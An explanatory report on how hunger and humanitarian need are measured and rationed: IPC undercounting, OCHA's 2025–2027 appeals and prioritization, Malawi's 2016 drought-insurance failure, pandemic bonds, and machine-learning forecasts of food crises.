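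EDGE Lab also reports that IPC projections were neither systematically higher nor lower than the groups' later classifications of the same period. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but it does not show whether analysts undercount hunger, because the same groups produce both figures. If they are equally cautious each time, the two figures will agree and both will be too low.

The bunching result is the more secure of the two main findings because it does not depend on any indicator being right. The one-in-five estimate is much larger, but it depends on the cut-offs. Together, the findings make it unlikely that working groups generally inflate need, as donors had suspected they did, though some groups may still do so. They do not establish how many people the groups miss.

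### What a model would learn from these figures

In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, Michelson says the groups tend to be more conservative when their indicators contradict each other. A risk model trained on IPC classifications uses the groups' conclusions as its target variable, so it learns to reproduce their caution.

As a check, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each group's estimate from the survey indicators. Its predictions did not cluster below 20 percent, which they took as further evidence that the cluster came from the groups and not from the surveys. This might suggest that a model could remove the bias.

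Replacing the working group's estimates with predictions from a linear regression fitted to them would remove only the smaller part of the undercount. The predictions would follow a smooth curve, so the cluster at the 20 percent line would disappear, but the threshold accounted for only about 6.5 percent of the overall shortfall. That shortfall would remain because a standard linear regression with a constant term produces predictions with the same average as the figures it was fitted to. If the surveys in a country point to 42 percent on average and the working group's estimates average 34, the predictions will also average 34.

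Using a different target variable could bring the threshold effect back. A model that predicts the phase instead of the share of people would learn from areas that the groups had moved just below the line and called Phase 2. A model that can detect how far the indicators disagree might also learn to associate disagreement with less hunger, when it may only mean that the analysts were unsure.

The usual test of a model would not reveal this. Developers compare its predictions with cases they kept out of the training data, but those cases are also working groups' conclusions. A model that copied the groups' caution perfectly could therefore score better than one that estimated hunger more accurately. If a working group then used the model as a second opinion, the model would tend to confirm estimates that the same caution had made too low.

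## United Nations aid appeals since 2025: choosing whom to help by severity

Every December the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) uses the IPC's hunger figures in a larger count of people who need emergency help of any kind, including shelter, health care and protection from violence. It then asks donors to pay for helping some of them. In 2025 donors cut aid so sharply that OCHA had to redo its appeal mid-year. OCHA now identifies a smaller group within each appeal that agencies will try to help first. It has also narrowed its definition of who is in need, which is harder to defend.

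### The June 2025 appeal

The original plan for 2025 was to help 178.7 million people for $44 billion. Then the US government froze its foreign aid in January, and several European governments announced cuts of their own. In March the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, asked every country team to go back through its plan and pick out the most urgent cases. The results are in OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025):

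| | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 298.9 million | No figure |
| Targeted in the original plan | 178.7 million | $44 billion |
| Prioritized in June 2025 | 114.4 million | $29.1 billion |

Country teams started from people and places rated 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale, and kept the activities that save lives. Plans for refugees and migrants ranked activities instead of places, with food, water and registration at the top, schooling and livelihoods next, and long-term integration mostly dropped. These plans kept 27.8 million of their 35 million people, or 79 percent. If the two kinds of plan do not overlap, the country plans kept only about 60 percent. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in urgency, but some probably comes from the difference in method.

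OCHA rationed aid explicitly, publishing the old and new figures together and citing the funding cuts as the reason. If donors had doubled their contributions, OCHA could have put 64 million people back on the list without revising any estimate of need.

Donors did not fully fund even the shorter list. By April 2026, OCHA had recorded $15.98 billion for 2025, 55 percent of the reduced sum. Funding was down 36 percent from $24.92 billion in 2024, but the number of people reached through country plans fell by only 15 percent, from 115.7 million to 97.8 million. This may be partly because agencies gave each person less. In the Central African Republic, more than half of those who received help got a third of the planned amount.

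### Three tiers in 2026

OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) built the short list in from the start:

| Tier | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 239 million | No figure |
| Targeted | 135 million | $33 billion |
| Prioritized | 87 million | $23 billion |

The two lower tiers are also mostly explicit rationing. Cameroon's plan states that about 1.1 million people in need will not be targeted because of limited resources. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, agencies target areas at severity 3 and 4, giving priority to severity 4. They promise to extend help to less severe areas if more money comes in, but the extra money would not change any area's severity rating.

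Other plans are less clear about how planners arrived at their numbers. *Framing the types of decision-making challenges*, from the humanitarian research network ALNAP, names Afghanistan's revised 2025 plan as one of the few that explain their method in any detail. Planners there told agencies to cut the share of people targeted in line with expected funding, and to consider leaving provinces where aid groups had already scaled back. The rule is harsh, but an Afghan official or a donor could at least read it and object. In Yemen, planners cut the number of people they aimed to reach with nutrition aid from 7.8 million to 2 million, according to the charity Concern Worldwide.

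People also drop the explanations for figures when they repeat them. In October, Fletcher said "We have 87 million people to reach" (Global Issues, *‘Money alone won’t get us there’*, 2026), although the appeal aimed to help 135 million. Two weeks later he acknowledged that needs went far beyond the people selected (Heilprin, *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B*, 2026).

### Funding in late 2026

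On 7 December 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) reported that donors had covered 45 percent of the 2026 appeal, while Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026) reported about 71 percent.

Reuters was probably referring to the $23 billion for the prioritized group. Seventy-one percent of that is $16.3 billion, which would also be 45 percent of the full appeal if the total had grown from $33 billion to about $36 billion during the year. The priority plan's shrinking shortfall also fits this reading. It was more than $14 billion in March, according to UNRIC's *UN campaign to support 87 million lives still underfunded* (2026), and more than $8 billion in October, according to Heilprin.

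The same money can therefore make a plan look mostly funded or less than half funded, depending on the size of the plan it is measured against. In June 2025, likewise, the $5.5 billion received was about 12 percent of the original appeal and 19 percent of the reduced one.

Agencies reached 95 million people in 2026, while 31 million with severe needs received no aid, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). OCHA blamed a shortage of money and a lack of access.

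For 2027, OCHA is asking for $37 billion to help 148 million people, 13 million more people than in 2026. Donors had just left a large part of the previous appeal unpaid, so the increase is some evidence that OCHA does not set targets only by the money it expects. It attributed the larger request to growing needs and rising costs, although its count of people in need fell slightly, from 239 million to 234 million. Needs could have grown despite the lower count if they became more severe, or if the count now misses some people who need help.

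### How the severity ratings work

The count of people in need comes from the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF), which combines evidence on food, health, water, shelter, protection and other needs into one rating. Like the IPC, it has five levels, but an area can be rated differently on each scale. OCHA describes JIAF severity 4 as extreme and severity 5 as catastrophic.

For 2026 the country teams applied the framework more strictly. In general, they counted people as in need only if they lived in an area at severity 3 or above, and only if a recent shock such as fighting, a flood or an epidemic had caused the trouble. Chronic poverty alone no longer qualified. In at least five of the country plans that OCHA summarises, this was the main reason the number in need fell:

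| Country | In need, 2026 | Change from 2025 | What the planners changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 4.0 million | −42% | Dropped areas at severity 1 and 2, and stopped analysing 17 of 70 departments |
| DR Congo | 14.9 million | −30% | Counted fewer kinds of shock and focused on the most severe areas |
| Burkina Faso | 4.4 million | −25% | Dropped areas below severity 3 and rated larger areas as single units |
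| Mali | 5.1 million | −24% | Dropped areas below severity 3 and needs with chronic causes |
| Cameroon | 2.9 million | −12% | Dropped areas below severity 3 |

Planners in Chad, Congo, Mali and Cameroon wrote that the lower figure did not reflect any real or major improvement. Planners in Burkina Faso saw some progress on water and food but also attributed most of the fall to the criteria. Rating larger areas can also hide a district that is badly off.

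The strangest figure is for Congo, where the IPC projected that 26.6 million people would be in Phase 3 or above in the first half of 2026, while the appeal counts 14.9 million as needing any humanitarian help. At least 11.7 million Congolese are therefore in crisis or worse on the IPC's scale but not "in need" by OCHA's count. The appeal found the most acute needs in the eastern war zone, so most of these people presumably live elsewhere.

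### Is the lower count covert rationing?

The Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, warned in its publication *2026* (2025) that the drop in the number of people in need, from 305 million at the start of 2025 to 239 million, does not mean that needs decreased. The UN had adopted a narrower definition of who is in need, partly in response to the funding cuts.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower definition. Some aid workers think that humanitarian appeals had grown to include services that governments and development agencies should provide. A school or a pension may help a poor person who has not been hit by a war or a flood more than emergency rations would. On this view, the old count was too broad and should have been corrected even if money had been plentiful.

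The timing gives this view some support. ALNAP's *Humanitarian year in review* (2025) notes that tighter rules cut the number of people counted as in need by 25 percent between the 2023 and 2025 plans, before the US freeze. But funding had been falling since 2022, so money could still have been a motive. ALNAP also found the basis for the latest reduction unclear. The development agencies that are supposed to take over often have less to spend as well.

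Chad's planners were unusually frank in writing that the change "aligns figures with available financial resources" and with sharper prioritization. Of the five cases, this comes closest to covert rationing, because a doubled budget might well have brought some of the missing three million people back into the count. The planners' admission is in a country summary, while donors and journalists quote the global total, which includes Chad's 4 million, by itself. OCHA did add a note to the global figure explaining that it reflected "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering", but anyone who sees only the two global totals will still think that need fell by more than a fifth.

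In the Central African Republic, a shortage of money had the opposite effect. Planners there normally count people affected by shocks in the previous 12 months. For 2026 they extended this to 24 months, because aid agencies could do so little in 2025 and many of the people they missed still needed help. The total still fell by 9 percent, partly because security had improved and partly because planners left long-term needs to development agencies. But to keep the count honest when funding falls, planners should continue to include people whom nobody has helped, as the longer window does.

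OCHA rations openly when it chooses 135 million people to target and 87 million to put first. The cut in the number of people in need is due partly to a defensible change of definition and partly to a shortage of money that influenced the estimate. No one can tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

### What happens at the cut-off

Reclassifying one area can change the chances that people in another will receive aid. In Cameroon, for example, Bui division moved from severity 3 to severity 4 for 2026, into the range that planners prioritize, while Boyo and Donga-Mantung moved the other way.

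Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, worked out the arithmetic of such changes for public services in general. They compared two rules. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top group, then everyone in the next, and so on until it reaches a group it cannot serve in full. Everyone in that cut-off group has the same chance:

chance = (places − people in higher groups) / people in the cut-off group

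Groups below it get nothing. Under weighted shares, each group gets a fixed fraction of the places, whatever its rank.

Suppose an agency has places for 55 of 100 people, whom it has sorted by severity into groups of 10, 30 and 60, with the most severe first. Strict ranking gives places to all 40 people in the first two groups. That leaves 15 places for the 60 people in the last group, so each has a 25 percent chance of getting one.

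Suppose that analysts move 10 people from the last group up to the middle one. The top two groups now have 50 people between them, so only 5 places are left for the remaining 50, and their chance of getting one falls to 10 percent, although neither their situation nor the budget has changed. If the 10 were worse off than the analysts had thought, this is how the system should work. But if the rating was a close call, a small judgement about 10 people has cut the chance for 50 others by more than half.

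Cutting the budget has an even larger effect. The weighted shares in this table are 20 percent for the top group and 40 percent for each of the others, chosen only as an illustration:

| Places | Rule | Group of 10 | Group of 30 | Group of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Strict ranking | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 55 | Weighted shares | 100% | 73% | 37% |
| 41 | Strict ranking | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 41 | Weighted shares | 82% | 55% | 27% |
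| 30 | Strict ranking | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 30 | Weighted shares | 60% | 40% | 20% |

With 55 places, strict ranking makes someone in the middle group four times as likely to get help as someone in the last group. With 41 places the ratio is 60 to one, and with 40 the last group has no chance. Under weighted shares, the ratio is two to one in all three cases. Moving 10 people from the last group to the middle group also has a different effect than it does under strict ranking. With 55 places and weighted shares, it raises the last group's chance from 37 to 44 percent and lowers the middle group's from 73 to 55 percent, because more people now share the middle group's fixed allotment.

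Moon and Guha focused mainly on people who are spread unevenly across the groups, such as refugees. They took shelter figures from a large North American city and assumed that officials housed families before single adults. If there was housing for only 5 percent of people in the shelters, 5.5 percent of refugees would get it, compared with 4.4 percent of everyone else. Non-refugees get proportionally less housing because fewer of them are in families, even though nobody in the model discriminates against them.

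The gap there is only about one percentage point, but it gives refugees a 26 percent better chance of getting a home. Weighted shares of 70 percent for families and 30 percent for single adults would halve that advantage to 13 percent. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, so the size of the improvement means little. Still, when money is short, a gap that looks small to a planner can be large in relative terms.

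Weighted shares have a serious drawback of their own, shown in the bottom row of the table. With 30 places, they leave four of the 10 worst-off people without help so that 12 of the 60 least badly off can get it. Few people would choose that if the worst-off group were starving and the least badly off were only short of food.

UN aid does not follow either rule closely, because donors often reserve money for particular countries and armies block roads. If all 31 million people with severe needs who got nothing in 2026 were among the 87 million prioritized, agencies reached 56 million of that group and 39 million people outside it. Under strict ranking, agencies would have helped all 87 million before anyone else. But OCHA's analysis shows that a larger share of aid is now going to people with the most severe needs, so the system is moving towards strict ranking, and the effects of strict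 ranking at the cut-off will probably grow.

### The worst off first

OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* describes the choices as "excruciating decisions" that the funding cuts forced on agencies. It justifies them by the principle of impartiality, under which aid should go first to the people in the most urgent distress, whoever they are. It also acknowledges that agencies may have to leave some places where needs are still considerable.

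In the *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025), 89 NGOs welcomed OCHA's effort to identify both the full number of people in need and those most in need. But they warned that the system had reached "the limits of 'severity of needs analysis'", and that earlier rounds of prioritization had left millions behind.

The NGOs do not specify those limits, but the funding figures imply one. A severity rating can justify helping someone at level 4 before someone at level 3, but it cannot help agencies choose between two people at level 4. Donors had not covered the cost of helping even the 87 million people prioritized, so who among them goes without depends on some other rule, or just on the location of the nearest aid office.

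Another problem is that people left off the list can get worse, so helping the worst off first can leave more people among the worst off the following year. A senior aid worker in Somalia told ALNAP that agencies were taking resources from the hungry (IPC Phase 3) to give to the starving (Phases 4 and 5), and feared that this would push Phase 3 areas into Phase 4. The number of supplementary feeding sites in Somalia, which treat children before they become severely malnourished, had fallen from 617 to 300. In the example of 100 people, suppose the budget is 40 places, just enough for the top two groups. If 10 of the 60 people who get nothing become worse and move up to the middle group, the 40 places no longer cover both groups, and the middle group's chance of getting help drops from 100 to 75 percent.

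OCHA's order of priority can still be right, because an agency that can save only one of two people has good reason to choose the one who will otherwise die this week. But the case for spending everything on the most severe cases is weaker when a cheaper treatment would stop others from becoming as severe. Concern Worldwide makes this argument about people who are not yet at the extreme end but will be more vulnerable "tomorrow, next week or next month".

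The ranking also depends on ratings that are now based on fewer surveys, and agencies have lost many of the local offices through which they used to learn that conditions were getting worse. ALNAP describes a loop in which agencies keep offices where the plan sends them, and planners then favour places where agencies still have offices. In the Central African Republic, reported cases of gender-based violence fell from 16,177 in the first nine months of 2024 to 10,372 in the same months of 2025. OCHA attributes most of the fall to the funding cuts, which had closed many of the services where survivors could report violence.

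## Malawi's drought insurance: a model that withheld a payout

UN planners decide whom to help after a crisis has begun, with whatever money donors have sent by then. Some African governments have tried to avoid depending on donors by buying drought insurance, which sets the payouts and their conditions in advance. This failed in Malawi in 2016, when the insurer's model estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, while officials counted 6.5 million who needed food aid.

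### Insurance without an assessor

A parametric insurer pays if a measurement or a model's estimate crosses the trigger in the contract, without first inspecting the damage as an ordinary insurer would.

The main attraction of this insurance is speed, because satellite readings of rainfall are available almost at once, while visiting millions of small farms would take months. Farmers also cannot trigger a payout by neglecting their crops, because they cannot influence the rain.

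The other attraction of insurance is independence from donors, who had waited for a famine declaration in Somalia in 2011. Simon Young, who ran the company that insured Malawi, pointed out in 2015 that donors had traditionally paid for almost all drought relief in sub-Saharan Africa. The German development bank KfW, which helped finance the company, also presented the insurance as a way for countries to depend less on donors.

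The drawback is basis risk, the gap between the model's estimate and the real loss. It can leave a country without a payout after a disaster, or give it one after a fairly good harvest.

### What Malawi bought

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency, founded in 2012, whose insurance company began selling drought cover in 2014. Three of its first four customers soon received $26 million between them, for $8 million in premiums. Malawi joined for the 2015/16 season and paid $4.7 million. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a study for the charity ActionAid, sets out the terms of the policy and the workings of ARC's model, Africa RiskView:

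1. The model takes satellite estimates of rainfall for each ten-day period of the growing season.
2. It compares the rain with the water that a reference crop needs at that stage. In Malawi the crop was maize. Up to 50 millimetres of surplus rain carries over in the soil to the next period.
3. It compares each district's result with the median of the last five seasons, and goes on only with districts that did worse.
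4. In those districts it uses fixed data on how vulnerable people are to estimate how many the drought has affected.
5. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.

The policy would pay only if the model put the number of people above 1.39 million and the cost above $58.58 million. Reeves worked out that Malawi would then receive about 27 percent of the excess, up to a limit of $30 million:

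payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million)

The two thresholds imply a cost of about $42 a person. If that cost stays the same at every scale, the policy works out like this:

| People affected | Modelled cost | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 20,594 (the model's first result) | $0.9 million | Nothing |
| 1.39 million (the trigger) | $58.6 million | Nothing |
| About 2 million (the later, corrected result) | About $89 million | $8.1 million |
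| 6.5 million (the official count) | About $274 million | $30 million, the limit |

The government and the UN put the cost of the whole response at $395 million. Even if the model had matched the official count, the insurance payout would have covered less than 8 percent of that cost.

### How the model arrived at 20,594

Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016, after a strong El Niño had ruined much of the harvest. In May a committee of government, UN and NGO analysts estimated that 6.5 million people in 24 of the country's 28 districts would be unable to meet their food needs over the coming year. The committee's field studies showed that the south was worst hit. But the insurance's model, Africa RiskView, estimated that 20,594 people were affected, all in two central districts, so the policy did not pay out.

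The numbers differ partly because the model and the committee counted different things. The model is meant to isolate the effect of one season's rain. The committee counted everyone who would go short of food, including people who had not recovered from the floods and drought of 2015 and people who could no longer afford maize, whose price had risen to more than 60 percent above its three-year average. Even a perfect drought model would therefore have given a lower number than the committee did, but hardly 300 times lower.

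To investigate, ARC and researchers from a Malawian agricultural university surveyed households about what they had planted. The model assumed maize that ripens in 120 to 140 days, but many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety, which by Reeves's account made up 60 percent of the crop. Slower maize can recover from a dry spell if rain comes later, but the faster variety doesn't have time to. When the model was rerun with the correct maize, the estimate rose to about 2 million.

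One assumption could change the answer nearly a hundredfold, which is alarming. The third step is probably part of the reason, because it works as a threshold. A district adds nobody to the total while it stays above its five-year median, but a slight drop below that can add a great many people at once. Most of the previous five years had also been dry, so the median already represented a poor season, and at first only two districts fell below it.

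The maize variety may not explain the whole error, because ARC had found in an earlier check that changing it raised the estimate, but not enough to trigger a payout. Its analysts listed other weaknesses in the model, such as ignoring how much faster crops lose water in extreme heat. They called the case a "perfect storm" in which errors that usually cancel out had all shifted the estimate in the same direction. African Risk Capacity (2016) described the corrected result as "a reasonable representation of the situation on the ground", but the figure was less than a third of the official count.

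### A payout eight months late

ARC announced on 14 November 2016 that it would pay about $8.1 million, and the money reached Malawi in January 2017. Malawi had planned on a payout in May, so that food distribution could start by August. The World Food Programme had warned that food had to be in place before the November rains made many remote roads impassable.

ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a decision, and accounts of what happened in those months conflict. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused a review and that the government had to take its case to the board. In September a Malawian newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggested to Reeves that they had bargained. ARC said they had not negotiated and had only agreed to change the reference crop. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed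 for a payment to protect the reputation of climate insurance, while Germany, one of ARC's two main backers, insisted on not setting a precedent for negotiating payouts after the event.

ARC says it issued an amended policy and then paid under it. The correction was justified, but a trigger is supposed to prevent either side from changing the terms after the outcome is known.

### Was it worth buying?

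ActionAid was hardly neutral, since it wanted rich countries to give grants instead. But its best argument comes from a cost-benefit analysis that ARC itself had requested. In that analysis, the economists Clarke and Hill concluded that governments should budget for losses that recur every five years or so, rather than insure against them. All of ARC's policies up to then covered droughts of about that frequency.

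Clarke and Hill assumed that it costs $1.50 in premiums to deliver $1 in payouts. At that rate, Malawi's premiums over five years, $23.5 million in total, would buy about $15.7 million in payouts on average. A savings fund would keep the whole $23.5 million. But if drought came in the first year, the fund would hold only $4.7 million, while the insurance could pay up to $30 million if its model detected the drought.

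Based on Africa RiskView's results, ARC calculated that the same policy would have paid $15.6 million for the previous season, 2014/15, when 2.8 million Malawians needed food aid. That is nearly twice what the policy eventually paid for 2015/16, even though 2015/16 was the worse year.

ARC rejected ActionAid's findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model, VOA reported. The chair of its insurance company, Lars Thunell, said the case showed the need for more care in checking the data that countries supply. This response is partly fair, since Malawi's government had agreed to the maize assumption and the satellite readings matched the country's rain gauges. But ARC sold a policy that depended on what farmers planted without checking that its information was up to date. The household survey that revealed the mistake would have been far more useful before the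 season.

Malawian officials also told Reeves that they had asked for separate cover for each region. They had good reason to ask, since an earlier scheme based on average national rainfall had never paid out. Good rain in one part of the country had always offset drought in another. ARC says that someone raised the idea but nobody discussed it thoroughly.

### Payouts since 2017

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016/17 but later returned, with regional triggers. Artemis' *Malawi to receive parametric drought insurance payout from ARC* describes a payout of at least $14.2 million in 2022, after the country's driest season since 1981. ARC planned to pay that June, whereas the money for the 2016 drought did not arrive until January 2017.

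In August 2024, after another El Niño drought, Malawi received $11.2 million to support more than 350,000 households, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. That is at most $32 a household. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) said the region's payouts would probably fall short of what people needed. Malawi received another $3.4 million in July 2025, according to The Southern African Times' *Malawi Receives US$3.3 Million Insurance Payout from ARC to Address Drought Impacts* (2025). Africa RiskView had estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million Malawians in the 2024/25 season, according to the EU's development site Capacity4dev. The model no longer seems to miss large droughts in Malawi, but the payouts are still small.

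In the 2023/24 and 2024/25 seasons, ARC also piloted "anticipatory" drought insurance in Malawi and Zambia, which pays earlier and was offered in addition to the usual end-of-season cover. The Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity* sets out a method for weighing its costs and benefits. Earlier money can prevent more harm, but the model has less of the season's rainfall data by then, so basis risk should be higher. Neither regional triggers nor earlier payments give a government a way to contest an estimate it believes is wrong.

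### Ebola and the pandemic bonds

A trigger can also fail people even when every figure is accurate. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility raised money by selling bonds to investors. The bonds paid high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of the investors' capital would go to poor countries. Germany, Japan and Australia contributed about $205 million, part of which paid the interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

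The bonds would release $45 million after 250 Ebola deaths and more after 750, Strohecker reported for Reuters. The deaths also had to be spread over more than one country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 had killed 2,169 people, nearly three times the higher threshold, and was still going on, but the bonds had paid nothing. According to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, this was because too few people had died in any other country.

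Michael Bennett of the World Bank explained that the bonds were meant for outbreaks that cross borders. The trigger therefore worked as written, and better data would not have changed the result. If there was a mistake, it was in choosing what to cover. A border crossing may be a reasonable sign that an outbreak threatens the world, but it is a poor measure of how badly Congo needed money.

Unlike Malawi's policy, the facility had a "cash window", a share of the donations set aside so that a committee could pay for outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' conditions. Congo received money from it.

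The bonds finally paid out for COVID-19. On 17 April 2020, five weeks after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, an independent firm confirmed that the outbreak met the conditions on size, spread and growth. The facility allocated $195.84 million ten days later. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) notes that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62 percent of reported cases when the conditions were met. By that measure the money came early for many of them, although official counts missed cases wherever tests were scarce. The facility closed in April 2021.

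### The Famine Action Mechanism

In September 2018 the World Bank, the UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services announced a much more ambitious trigger, the Famine Action Mechanism (World Bank, 2018). It would use a set of machine learning models called "Artemis" to forecast food crises in real time, and its alerts would release money that donors had agreed on beforehand.

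Critics doubted that the problem was a lack of good forecasts. The Monkey Cage's *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (2018) pointed out that donors already had early warnings and that aid agencies were chronically short of money.

By 2020 the initiative's ambitions had shrunk. The World Bank's *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)* describes the forecasting as "preliminary work" to complement FEWS NET and the IPC. One of the models produced for it estimated the chance of a food crisis in each of 1,162 districts a year ahead. Its users had to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a crisis. The World Bank's *Modeling food crises*, written by the model's developers, says that "models alone are not enough" because decisions about a response involve human and economic questions outside a model's scope. The initiative had more influence on funding. It helped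 shape UN trials of early aid and a World Bank fund that pays for early responses to slow crises.

One of those trials, in Somalia, released $15 million in June 2020 when forecasts of hunger crossed a trigger. Gettliffe (2021), in *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, found that the planners had prepared for drought but had not made drought a condition for releasing the money. The hunger came from COVID-19, locusts and floods, and aid workers had to adapt a drought plan that allowed them little flexibility. Malawi's trigger, by contrast, responded only to a shortage of rain, so it did not cover people who were hungry because of high prices or the previous year's floods. A broad trigger covers more causes of hunger, but the plan attached to it is more likely not to suit the cause.

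### Fixed rules and the cost of correcting them

Bharadwaj, King and Budimir (2025) report in *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* that trigger-based aid schemes released only $111 million in 2024, less than 0.5% of the humanitarian funding the UN recorded that year. They also found that politics often delays early action even when forecasts show that a disaster is likely.

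When a trigger works automatically, its strength is that nobody can adjust it to suit the circumstances. An insurer cannot dispute a claim to save money, a government cannot exaggerate its losses, and donors cannot wait to see whether someone else will pay. But in Malawi, the same rigidity kept the model's figure of 20,594 in force for months after officials had found hunger in most of the country.

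Allowing appeals would help, but it would raise premiums. Suppose a country has two droughts in ten years, and each should trigger a $10 million payout. The model misses one drought and triggers a $10 million payout in a year without one. The country still receives the $20 million the insurer planned for, but half of it comes in the wrong year. If the government can appeal, it will contest the missed drought but not the unneeded payout. A successful appeal raises the total to $30 million, so premiums have to rise by half.

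A separate fund for disasters that a model misses, like the cash window that paid for the Ebola response, would keep premiums down. But someone has to finance the fund and a committee has to decide when to use it, which brings back some of the discretion that governments bought insurance to avoid.

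## Machine learning models that forecast food crises

The model behind Malawi's insurance followed rules written by people, including one that assumed the wrong maize variety. Machine learning models derive their rules from past records, so their mistakes are more likely to come from those records. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest attempts to forecast hunger this way, and its authors include IPC and OCHA staff. It uses models trained to forecast, three, six or nine months ahead, whether an area will be in Phase 3 or above.

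### What the models learn from

The dataset contains monthly records for areas in 80 countries from June 2007 to May 2024. Its 83 potential predictors include measures of rainfall, vegetation, food prices, fighting, displacement, disasters and population. The target variable is whether the area was in Phase 3 or above. Machefer and colleagues built separate models for IPC phases and FEWS NET phases. The IPC models therefore learn to predict what working groups concluded, including their tendency to undercount hunger.

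The models were trained on data from far fewer than 80 countries. IPC phases were available for 49 countries, starting in 2017, and FEWS NET phases for 28, starting in 2011, with long gaps in both. In a typical round of testing, the IPC models were trained on data from 28 countries and the FEWS NET models on data from 15.

Many kinds of model need a value for every variable, and keeping only complete records would have cut the IPC models' 28 countries to 14. The researchers therefore also used two methods that accept missing values, HistXGBoost and TabPFN, and kept records missing up to 20 percent of the variables. HistXGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers had already trained to work with tables of data.

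These two methods did almost as well when the researchers withheld an area's last known phase, with no score falling by more than 7 percentage points. That is promising for countries such as Ethiopia, where IPC analyses stopped for years. But researchers can check a forecast only if someone later classified the area, so they cannot tell from these results how well the models would work in places that analysts never reach.

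The researchers also filled gaps in the conflict databases with zeros. This is usually right, because the databases don't list peaceful months. But if a siege or a communications blackout keeps news of fighting from getting out, the model still receives a zero, as if the area were calm.

### Measuring forecasts when crises are rare

Suppose nine of a country's 100 districts will be in crisis in three months. A model flags nine districts and is right about four of them.

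| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 86 |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that were right. Here it is 90 percent, slightly lower than the 91 percent that a model would get by never flagging anything.

Precision and recall are more useful here. Precision is the share of flagged districts that do end up in crisis, and recall is the share of crisis districts that the model flagged. Both are 4 out of 9, or 44 percent. The F1 score combines them:

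F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the two are equal, F1 is the same number, so here it is 0.44.

Most models produce a probability, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a district is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more crises but raises more false alarms. PR-AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of cases that are crises, which would be 0.09 in this country.

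The example is close to Nigeria's results. Crises made up 9.2 percent of the Nigerian cases in the IPC test, and HistXGBoost's best F1 score there was 0.456. That score is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best cut-off for each country after they knew the outcomes.

If each district in the example has 100,000 people, the five missed districts have at least 100,000 people in crisis, since at least 20 percent of the people in a Phase 3 area are in crisis. If 90 of a country's 100 districts were in crisis, five missed districts would be only about 6 percent of the districts in crisis, and aid agencies would probably be working nearly everywhere already. Where crises are rare, agencies may have no staff nearby to notice the mistake.

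The choice of cut-off can also hide rationing. A lower cut-off might flag 20 districts and catch seven of the nine crises. If officials can afford to help only nine districts and raise the cut-off until the list fits, it will look as if the model forecast no crisis in the districts they drop.

### How well the models did

The models were clearly better than random guessing, by 15 to 50 percentage points of PR-AUC. A harder test is to compare them with a forecast of no change, which simply repeats an area's last known status. These are the results for TabPFN, the best model, at three months:

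| Test | TabPFN | No change |
|---|---|---|
| IPC phases, all areas (accuracy) | 87% | 84% |
| FEWS NET phases, all areas (accuracy) | 90% | 90% |
| IPC phases, areas whose status varied over time (F1) | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| FEWS NET phases, areas whose status varied over time (F1) | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The model predicted IPC phases somewhat better than a forecast of no change did. For FEWS NET phases, its yes-or-no predictions were no better. Its probabilities are still useful because a donor can prepare more for a district with an 80 percent chance of a crisis than for one with a 30 percent chance, and a forecast of no change doesn't include probabilities.

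The researchers also tried to forecast Phase 4 or above, and moves into a crisis or deeper into one. Neither worked well, because there were too few examples. In half of the test periods, they made up less than 5 percent of cases. This is a serious limit because donors who can see that a district is already in Phase 3 mainly want to know whether it will get worse and which calm district will be next.

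The model's PR-AUC in each country depended heavily on how common crises were there. In Haiti it was 1.000 under the IPC, but 99.6 percent of cases were crises, so random guessing would have scored 0.996 and the model could improve on guessing very little. In Nigeria it was only 0.429, despite more than 11,000 test observations, but that was nearly five times what guessing would have achieved. The model was arguably more useful in Nigeria, although nobody should rely on it alone there.

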